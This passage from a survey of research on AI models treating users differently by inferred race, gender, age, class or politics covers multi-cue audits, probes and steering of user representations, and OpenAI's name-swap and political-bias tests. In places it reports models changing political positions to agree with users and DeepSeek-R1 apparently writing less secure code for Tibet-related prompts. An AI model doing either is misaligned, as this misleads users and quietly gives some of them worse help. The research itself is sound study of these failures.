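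The content of the answers is better evidence, since random variation is unlikely to produce answers about border security for one side and voter registration for the other. The opinions affected answers on subjects the user had not mentioned, which happened with only one of the six systems in Timoneda's scripted conversations. Four opinions that all point to the same party are a stronger cue than views on abortion alone. ChatGPT may also treat custom instructions as a request to adapt its answers, although it adapted to opinions in memory too.

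ChatGPT saved support for diversity programmes to memory after one message, but had not saved opposition to them after twenty, so the researchers had to tell it to remember. The order of the conversations may explain some of this, since ChatGPT also took eight messages to save the Democratic user's view on abortion. If the pattern is real, though, memory could represent some users' politics less fully than others' before they ask anything.

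### The same group under different cues

All these experiments use a name, a dialect or a conversation to represent a group. If models respond to the group itself, different cues for that group should have similar effects. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salary and law, sent to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2. They indicated that the user was Black or white through a first name, a dialect, a past conversation or an explicit statement. For each question, they subtracted the blind baseline from the answer under each cue, then checked whether different cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

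The pattern of answers depended more on how the prompt indicated race than on which race it indicated. The shifts in answers had an average correlation of 0.98 across races when the cue type was the same, but only 0.66 across cue types when the race was the same. Dialect was the most distinctive cue, with an average correlation of 0.49 with the others.

The two races can be treated unequally even when the correlation is 0.98. Suppose that white names raise the suggested salaries for three jobs by $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, while Black names raise them by $500, $1,500 and $2,500. The correlation is perfect, but users with Black names are told to ask for $500 less each time. The figure of 0.66 may overstate how well the cues agree. Both sets of shifts are measured from the same baseline, so random error in the baseline affects both and makes them look more alike.

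Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and white users separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significantly different results in opposite directions, one towards Black users and the other towards white users. The same kind of reversal occurred for gender, also in eight of nine. They then took the direction indicated by most cues as the reference and found that a single cue would have indicated the opposite direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

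The majority isn't necessarily right. Results for dialect and conversation history differed from it most often on race, and users give both cues simply by writing. Results for first names rarely differed from it, but a name usually reaches the model only if the user or the operator supplies it.

Salary advice varied with both the model's guess about the user's race and the prompt's reading level. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was white, after controlling for reading level and the race the prompt was meant to convey. The intended race had no significant effect of its own. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with a $254 lower suggestion from GPT-5.2 but a $400 higher one from OLMo-2. These are associations, and some other feature of the prompts could have influenced both a model's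 guess about race and its advice.

### Why cues can agree and still give different verdicts

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, appear at first to contradict these findings, because they found very high correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. They tested six cues on seven models. Four were a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the system prompt, where operators put their instructions, or in the user's message. The other two were conversations, written either by people or by a model. The 1,666 tasks included Kearney and colleagues' questions, medical claims to check, and Reddit quarrels in which the model had to decide whether the person telling the story was at fault.

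Weeber and colleagues correlated the raw answers without subtracting a baseline, and high correlations between raw answers mostly reflect differences in salary between jobs. Suppose that a model with no cue suggests salaries of $40,000, $80,000 and $120,000 for three jobs. One cue changes these to $41,000, $79,000 and $121,000, and another changes them to $39,000, $81,000 and $119,000. The jobs rank in the same order under both cues, so the rank correlation that Weeber and colleagues used would be exactly 1. But the two cues move every salary in opposite directions, so the correlation between the changes is −1.

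The cues differed much more when Weeber and colleagues tested for gaps between groups. They looked for gaps by age, gender and race in eight sets of tasks, so each cue could produce up to 24. Names in the system prompt produced one significant gap, conversations written by people produced nine, and explicit statements in the user's message produced 20. Another cue produced the same pattern of significant differences for only two of the nine gaps found with human conversations.

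Some effects appeared only when the prompt stated the user's identity. When it stated the user's age, models suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, perhaps because they treated age as a sign of experience. In the Reddit quarrels, verdicts tended to match the Reddit community's more often for Black users than for white users when a conversation implied the user's race, but less often when the prompt stated it.

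For human conversations, the finding of nine gaps in 24 comparisons is less secure than it appears. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group and did not control the topics. If one group happened to discuss luxury travel and another debt, the model could give them different advice without responding to race or age. The significance test also treated the many answers generated from the same five conversations as separate observations, which makes chance differences between conversations look like reliable differences between groups.

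### What a single cue can support

An audit that uses one cue measures only how a model responds to that cue. To conclude that the model is or isn't biased against a group, auditors need evidence that other cues have similar effects, and in the models tested so far they often don't. A company could find almost no bias by testing only names in the system prompt, or find bias nearly everywhere by testing only explicit statements. Swapping names in real ChatGPT requests makes an audit more realistic, but it still tests only names.

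Single-cue experiments are still useful despite these limits. If a chatbot stores users' names, its developer needs to know whether names change its advice, even if dialect has a different effect. A worse answer to someone who writes in dialect is also unfair to that person, whether or not others of the same race get worse answers too. But it is a mistake to treat the size or direction of one cue's effect as a fixed property of how the model treats a group.

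Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues, reporting each result separately, and checking what else each cue changes, such as reading level. Given the evidence on topic, studies that use conversation histories also need either many conversations per group or conversations matched by topic. Otherwise, the effect of a few unusual conversations can be mistaken for a difference between groups.

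Both studies of multiple cues tested them one at a time, but a chatbot may receive several together. The tenant who writes in dialect has also asked about night-shift pay, and his name may be in the chatbot's memory. The effects of these cues on the advice he gets could add up to a larger gap than any single-cue test would find, or partly cancel out if they work in opposite directions.

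## Evidence from inside the model

Comparing a chatbot's answers can show how much a set of cues changes its advice, but not whether the model has inferred anything about the user. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine what it computes before it answers.

A language model splits its input into short pieces of text called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's activation can carry information from the whole conversation.

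A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that, say, the user is a woman:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The *x*s are the entries, the *w*s are weights that the probe has learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activation in that direction raises the probability. Steering uses such a direction to change the model's answers. While the model runs, researchers replace an activation *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is the direction and *N* is the strength, and the model continues from the altered activation. Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

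A probe can detect a fact about the user even if the model never uses it. Suppose an activation has only two entries. One tracks the job the user is asking about, and the model bases its salary suggestion on that alone. The other tracks how formal the user's greeting was. If older users greet more formally, a probe can use the second entry to predict age, but deleting that entry would leave every suggested salary unchanged. Only an intervention such as steering or ablation can show that an entry affects the model's output.

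### Probes for age, gender, education and class

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict four user traits from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They lacked suitable real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 by role-playing users with a given trait. After the last user message in each conversation, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained the probes on the activation of its final token. On conversations not used for training, the best accuracy for each trait ranged from 0.94 for gender to 0.98 for age. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the wording.

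They trained a second set of probes without the added sentence and used these for steering. For each trait, the model answered 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, once while steered toward each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4 then judged which answer belonged to which group and was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. Guessing would give 50%.

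In one case, steering changed a factual claim. The model normally suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When steered to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available. Which flights exist does not depend on the user's income, even if a poorer user might welcome cheaper suggestions.

In October 2026, Garg's reanalysis, *How High Is 0.6?*, undermined the probe results. Garg trained an ordinary classifier on counts of short word and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model's activations. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the published probes.

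| Trait | Probes for reading | Probes for steering | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A classifier using only the wording of the user's messages identified the user's trait with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98. This is unsurprising, since Chen and colleagues had instructed the role-playing models to make each conversation reflect that trait. Some of the clues also came from the models that wrote the dialogue, since accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's.

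Garg measures what a probe adds as a share of the room that the wording leaves:

(probe accuracy − wording accuracy) / (1 − wording accuracy)

For gender this gives (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92), or about 25%. But the wording classifier's margin of error runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the share could be anything from zero to 45%. Accuracy also rises across layers, but this may be only because later layers gather clues from the wording into the last token. As Garg says, the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

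This criticism does not affect the steering result, which does not depend on how accurate the probes are. Pushing activations along these directions changed the answers, so the model can respond to whatever the directions encode. It is less clear how much this happens in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the trait, and used a steering strength that had worked on other questions. A direction learned from role-played poor users may also encode talk of tight budgets, which could change travel advice even if the model does not represent the user's class.

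### Stereotyped cues and stated identity

Garg's method does not discredit probes in general. For example, a wording classifier that had learned to tell true from false comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while published probes reached 0.97. A probe is more informative when its test examples use different words from its training examples.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes only on introductions in which users either stated their age, gender, race or class or said nothing about it. They then tested the probes on 14,000 scripted conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. The training data included statements like "I am Asian" but no mention of miso soup. If a probe classifies a user as Asian after they mention miso soup, the mention must have moved the model's activations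 toward those that the explicit statement produces.

This often happened in the three models tested, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. After six rounds of conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, with no race stated, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the interests were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

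Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users said about themselves. When white users discussed interests associated with another race, Gemma's probe gave that race more often than the stated one. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which the user's interests went against stereotypes of their stated gender.

To correct such errors, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the model toward the group the user had named. By the end of the conversation, the model's most probable completion was that group in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. When they steered too strongly, the model answered with only the group's name.

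Steering worked much less well for users who had stated nothing. Pushing activations toward the "no information" class generally made the answers to indirect requests mention the stereotyped group even more often. Perhaps the probe learned this class from bland introductions, so the push made the activations more like those at the start of a conversation without removing what later messages had added. This matters because impartiality may require a model not to respond to any identity, and correcting its guess still leaves it with one to respond to.

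These readings have their own weaknesses. Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers inserted a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is", which could lead the model to make a guess it otherwise wouldn't. The age probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted toward "child" in conversations that gave no sign of the user's age.

### From stated cues to ordinary chats

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on stated cues transfer poorly to less artificial text. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts with stated cues, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on a collection that combined real chats with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. These scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each group equal weight.

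Holmov and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and had the probes predict the model's answers, not who the user really was. Probes trained on the models' answers about this mixed collection scored 0.70 to 0.72. Models therefore seem to represent users in ordinary chats, but not in quite the same form as after an explicit introduction. Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 probes scored much lower on real chats, where they had to predict how users described themselves. The two results are compatible because a model can hold a consistent guess about someone and be wrong.

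Holmov and colleagues also learned to compress each model's guesses into 128 numbers and write them into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Editing these numbers for Llama 3.1 8B changed 78% of the targeted multiple-choice answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random push of the same size. The edits also affected other outputs, including film recommendations, the protagonist of a story and whether the model refused a request. But changing one trait also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other traits, so an edit meant to alter only the user's gender may also alter their apparent income or education.

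The average user in these representations was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although the probes read these traits with limited confidence. This is another reason to doubt that a blind baseline is neutral.

### Linking activations to recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked models' activations to the responses users receive. For each of 50 scenarios, they had GPT-4o write conversations with the same sequence of topics. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained an implied cue, such as a reference to Kwanzaa or a piece of teenage slang. The neutral version replaced each cue with an uninformative phrase. In both versions, the user ended by asking for five films. The researchers tested nine groups, defined by race, gender or age, on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

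They measured the change in recommendations by the distance in meaning between the plot summaries of the two sets of films, and by the increase in the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the implied group. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

Inside the model, they subtracted the neutral activation from the cued one at the last token of the request:

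Δ*A* = *A*(cued conversation) − *A*(neutral conversation)

They then divided the length of this difference by the length of the activation for the film request alone, to compare layers. To find the relevant layers, they copied the cued activation into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the model's next-token probabilities toward those of the cued run. They averaged the differences over the ten layers with the greatest effect.

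Conversations with larger internal differences generally produced larger changes in recommendations. The highest of about 80 correlations was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B, so the size of the internal difference accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in film distance (0.87² ≈ 0.76). For Black cues, the correlation with the share of associated films was between 0.72 and 0.85 in all five models. Many correlations were much weaker, and for adult cues the correlation with film distance was below 0.2 in every model.

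A model cannot give different answers without some difference in its activations, so some correlation is inevitable. The correlations were strongest for the cues that changed recommendations most, which is more informative. Black cues and child cues changed recommendations in all five models, while white cues changed them in none, which matches what Kantharuban and colleagues found when users stated their race.

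### When two cues arrive together

Yan and colleagues also combined cues from two dimensions, such as race and age, in one conversation. Film distance changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes that the cues produced separately. If each cue alone moved the recommendations by 0.10, the two together would move them by about 0.12 to 0.14, not 0.20. This suggests that for a user like the tenant, whose dialect and past topics both carry cues, the combined effect would be larger than that of either cue alone but smaller than their sum. A list of five films may exaggerate the shortfall, because both cues can change only the same five places.

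The internal differences combined more simply. The researchers approximated the difference for a two-cue conversation as a weighted sum of the differences for each cue alone. For race and gender in Llama 3 8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 for each. Approximations using both cues scored 0.65 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for those using a single cue. The model's internal state therefore reflected both cues, even though its recommendations did not reflect their full sum.

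### Ablation compared with an instruction

To test whether the internal difference causes the change in recommendations, Yan and colleagues averaged Δ*A* over many conversations to obtain one direction *v* per dimension, then ablated it in three of the models. If *c* is the part of an activation that lies along *v*, ablation at strength α replaces it with

(1 − α)*c*

A strength of 1 deletes this part exactly. The researchers tried strengths up to 5. At 5, the part becomes −4*c*, which is four times its original size and in the opposite direction.

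They compared this with telling the model to ignore demographics. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B at strength 5. Each figure is the increase in the distance between the recommended films and those that the targeted cue produces on its own.

| Cues in the chat | Cue targeted | Ablation | Instruction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | Race | 0.176 | 0.027 | 6.6 |
| Race and gender | Gender | 0.078 | 0.031 | 2.5 |
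| Race and age | Race | 0.306 | 0.052 | 5.9 |
| Race and age | Age | 0.098 | 0.020 | 4.8 |
| Gender and age | Gender | 0.078 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| Gender and age | Age | 0.055 | 0.006 | 9.2 |

The ratio of 9.2 comes from the row where ablation had its smallest effect, and it is high mainly because the instruction did almost nothing. It also compares an instruction to ignore a cue with a strong push in the opposite direction, which does more than make the model ignore the cue. In three of six cases, the instruction made Mistral-7B's recommendations slightly more like those for the targeted cue. Yan and colleagues note that other researchers had already found that similar edits worked better than anti-bias prompts in hiring decisions.

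Counting the films associated with a group is a better test than measuring movement away from the films a cue produces, because that movement may not be toward neutral films. In Qwen3-8B conversations with race and age cues, ablating the race direction at strength 5 lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.128, or about 0.6 of a film in a list of five. Ablating a random direction had almost no effect. This difference is good evidence that the race direction influences the recommendations. The reduction grew steadily with strength, so exact deletion had a smaller effect.

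Removing one dimension without affecting the other was harder. Across 18 combinations of model, cue pair and target, the share of targeted films fell significantly in only seven, and the other dimension stayed the same in only three of those. In Mistral, ablating the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and left race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, however, removing race from conversations with race and age cues also lowered the share of age-associated films by 0.104. Such a side effect could harm a child, who benefits from age-appropriate recommendations. The edits did little damage to general ability, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

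### Topic or identity

If a user mentions Kwanzaa and the model then suggests films about Black characters, it may have inferred the user's race or simply continued the subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations. Their neutral conversations lack both the cue's subject matter and its hint about the user, so the direction they ablated may represent either.

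One of their own results suggests that subject matter plays a large part. When they tried to reconstruct a two-cue difference using another conversation with cues for the same groups, the average score fell from 0.65 to below 0.10. If the model mainly registered that the user was, say, a Black woman, the differences should have been much more similar across conversations. Ablation with an averaged direction still worked in some cases, so the conversations must have shared something, but that could be a broad theme such as Black culture.

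A better test would keep the topic the same and change the person it describes. One user could ask about their own Kwanzaa celebration, and another about a neighbour's. If the films changed as much for both, the topic would be the more likely explanation.

The evidence on recommendations is also narrow. Yan and colleagues tested book and article recommendations only with Llama 3 8B and only for single cues. For female cues, the correlation with the share of associated titles was 0.66 for films, 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles. None of these experiments measured whether a change in activations makes legal or medical help less accurate or thorough.

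### Larger models

Outside researchers cannot examine the activations of most leading models, and the models' written reasoning is a poor substitute. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that recent Claude models behaved slightly differently with well-known AI figures, but mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of the reasoning records examined.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation, the more of its content the description must have captured. Unlike probes, this method does not require choosing traits in advance. When the researchers applied it to Anthropic's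 Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context implied them.

The descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a theme more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They used editing to confirm that some descriptions captured causes of the model's behaviour, but those descriptions concerned a planned rhyme and a reward for even numbers, not the user's gender or occupation. For gender and occupation, the work shows that larger models represent something about the user, but not how much this representation changes the help they give.

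Their clearest case of a mistaken inference about a user comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model began its reply in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other conversations, the descriptions also referred early to the language of the reply, which was Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to switch languages when it detected faint signs of a foreign writer.

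## Evidence from chatbots in public use

The experiments so far used questions that researchers had chosen or written. How often real users get unequal treatment depends on what they ask, and they rarely ask whether someone should get a loan or go to prison. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that people use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

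Only the companies that run chatbots hold full records of these requests, and they cannot publish them without exposing their users. Eloundou and colleagues could study ChatGPT traffic because they worked at OpenAI, which develops it, but nobody outside the company can repeat their analysis on the same data. They published the hidden messages that pass a user's profile to the model, so others can run similar tests on their own prompts.

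A company's choice of what to test and report carries unusual weight here. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses. They would instead specify the processes that companies should follow when supplying or deploying one.

### Replaying real requests under another name

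Eloundou and colleagues ran a swap test on first names. They took English requests that ChatGPT's paying subscribers had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024, and removed personal details. GPT-4o then sorted the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, so that staff did not have to read private chats. About 30% of requests fitted one of these tasks. The final collection contained 1.1 million requests.

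The researchers then resent each request to a model with a different name in the user's stored profile, using names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. The name was a realistic cue to test because ChatGPT had access to it in about 15% of a user's chats at the time.

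One request in a public collection of chats was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about 5% of the time when the user's stored name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley. Changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference entirely, so a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model treats women in general.

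GPT-4o also served as the rater. Given a request and two answers, it rated whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers labeled each answer with the gender of the person who had received it, and GPT-4o rated almost any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the labels. The ratings were more sensible when the researchers hid the labels.

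Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. The study corrects for this by subtracting the pairs that fit the stereotype in reverse:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

Suppose the rater counts "education for her, engineering for him" as a harmful stereotype. Ashley received education projects about 50% of the time and Anthony about 5%, so the stereotyped pair comes up 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time and the reversed pair 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5% of the time, for a net rate of 45%. If both names had received education projects half the time, each pair would come up 25% of the time and the net rate would be zero.

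### Small differences, mostly in stories

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested on a random sample of requests. Open-ended tasks had higher rates because they leave the model more choices. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2% when writing stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also used GPT-4o to evaluate answers from GPT-4o-mini, the model they examined most closely, and found no statistically significant differences between groups in accuracy, clarity or general quality.

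OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall and in fewer than 1% of name-based differences. Together, the two figures imply that answers differed by name in more than a tenth of cases, though many of those differences were presumably trivial. In one of OpenAI's examples, Jack says "hi" and ChatGPT asks "How's it going?", while Jill gets "How is your day going?"

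Some differences that did not count as stereotypes could still matter. GPT-4o judged that the answer given to the user with a female name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, and the answer given to the user with a male name in 47.9%, with ties split evenly. If the difference is real, women get slightly simpler answers to the same questions. But human raters agreed with GPT-4o about which answer was simpler only 58% of the time, so readers might not notice the difference.

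The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, most of them chosen because they showed bias, this stage cut the models' stereotype rates to between about a third and a twelfth of their earlier levels. Before it, GPT-4o-mini responded to "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user was named Melissa, and one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models becoming more competent and so relying less on stereotypes.

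All of these rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement. The researchers checked it against people's ratings of answers to public prompts, with these results:

| Stereotypes about | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian users | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black users | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic users | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The agreement figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the direction of a rating means little when the rating is close to zero. Even so, the results for gender are much more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, which could mean that there were fewer or that it was worse at recognising them. Raters built on Llama and Claude models did not agree with people much better than GPT-4o did.

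### What changing only the name leaves out

Every request in the study came from a real person, whose background had already influenced its wording. The researchers then gave the model the same text under both names. If ChatGPT answers a question in dialect less thoroughly, it does so for both Emily and Lakisha, so the comparison shows no difference. The method also cannot detect the effect of topic, which influenced advice far more than group membership did in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

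Names may also be a particularly weak cue. In Weeber and colleagues' tests, names in the system prompt produced far fewer differences between groups than explicit statements of identity did. OpenAI's low rates fit that pattern. They are good evidence that a stored first name seldom leads ChatGPT to give answers that reflect gender stereotypes, but they cannot rule out that it gives worse help to someone who writes in dialect.

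The study did not examine age, education or class, and its users were all subscribers writing in English. People who pay for a chatbot probably differ from those who use the free version, including in how closely they resemble the "less-educated" users to whom Claude 3 Opus gave worse answers.

### The tests developers run now

OpenAI made the name test part of its standard evaluations, and it still appeared in 2026. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, describes a version in which a user opens with "Hi, I'm [NAME]" and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test uses more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. GPT-4o, by then two years old, still rates the answers. The names vary only in whether they are typical of men or of women.

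OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones and divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That adjustment is questionable for newer models, because the requests were GPT-4o-mini's weak points and a later model may have different ones. If a new model's bias rate were 1% on the selected requests and 0.5% on ordinary ones, dividing by ten would give 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate in normal use.

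On this measure, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The models may have little gender stereotyping left to remove, or the test may no longer be sensitive enough to detect improvement.

Tests of political even-handedness usually vary the question. *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, an internal OpenAI report that Fox News obtained, describes an automated test for slant in ChatGPT's answers. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded from five political perspectives, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. A model graded the answers for faults such as covering one side more fully, dismissing the user's view or stating a political opinion as ChatGPT's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3.

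Anthropic took a similar approach in a test it published in November 2025. It gave models pairs of requests on opposite sides of a political issue and compared how fully they helped with each.

Such tests show whether a model serves both sides of an argument, but they don't keep the question the same and change only the user. A loaded question also hints at the asker's politics, so a slanted answer could be a response to the wording, the person or both. Timoneda separated the two by having users reveal their politics before asking the same question about abortion, and GPT-5.5 took different positions with liberal and conservative users. A model could do well on tests that vary only the question and still change its position depending on the user's politics.

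OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's responses had nothing to do with politics. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, about one message in 200 contained a political view. If the same were true of ChatGPT generally, and all the responses showing bias were replies to such messages, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of those replies showed signs of bias. The populations differ, so this is only a rough guide to how much the rate depends on which responses are counted.

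### What OpenAI says its models should do

OpenAI based its political test on the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the company wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default". The 2025 Model Spec also addresses sycophancy. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a model may acknowledge a user's opinion but should not change its own position just to agree.

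This rule is close to Gert's definition of impartiality, with users as the group the model is impartial toward, and the facts and positions it gives them as the respect in which it is impartial. The rule lets models change their tone, examples and level of detail. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion appear to break it.

The rules also require different treatment in some cases, most clearly by age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model to apply stricter limits when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". The limits cover subjects including sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous challenges and emotional dependence. OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of this behaviour in August 2026, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories.

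The difficulty in protecting teenagers from harmful diet advice is predicting who is a teenager, since few people would object to the protection itself. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of users are under 18, and that a system correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it flags 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people under the stricter rules are adults. If such a system relied partly on spelling and sentence length, it would misclassify adults with little schooling more often than other adults. OpenAI's six categories measure how well the model keeps to the teenage limits, not how often it applies them to adults.

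OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. These include dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Two people can therefore ask the same chemistry question and get different answers because only one of them has been flagged. Whether that is impartial depends on why users are flagged. It would be defensible to flag someone for past attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, but not for a topic or dialect that is more common in one group.

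### Worse code for some groups

A hidden flaw in a competent-looking answer is harder to notice than stereotypes or political slant. The security company CrowdStrike reported an apparent case of such a flaw in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, to write software and varied the description of who or what the software was for. When the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of the programs had severe security weaknesses. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did.

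If the effect is real, it is a serious failure of impartiality, because the location should make no difference to how securely a program handles passwords or payments. Someone who cannot audit the code also cannot tell that they received a worse version. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the result. The company suggested that the weaknesses might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese government positions, and had no evidence that anyone had planned them.

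The finding calls for caution, partly because CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software and benefits from attention to the problem. It also tested many sensitive phrases and highlighted the largest increases, which tend to overstate the true effect. The prompts described the software's purpose or owner, usually without identifying the user, so the finding is closer to the topic effects in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study than to evidence that the model recognised a Tibetan user.

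### Memory and personalisation

The user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory in 2024. Eloundou and colleagues compared supplying the name through memory with supplying it through custom instructions. The tasks with the most stereotypes were largely the same for both methods, but stereotype rates across tasks were about twice as high when the name came from memory.

The message that accompanied custom instructions may explain the difference. According to that message, the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and the model should mention it only when a request was directly related to it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the two methods may have differed in other ways. But the same name had different effects depending on how the system presented it, so the findings from an audit of one feature may not apply to another.

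Developers are now building much more extensive personalisation than a stored name. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in September 2026, reports a trial of its effects on users. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, habits and personality. The third group's chatbot kept no information about them from one day to the next.

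As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, to the same extent. Those with personalised chatbots were no more likely than the others to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

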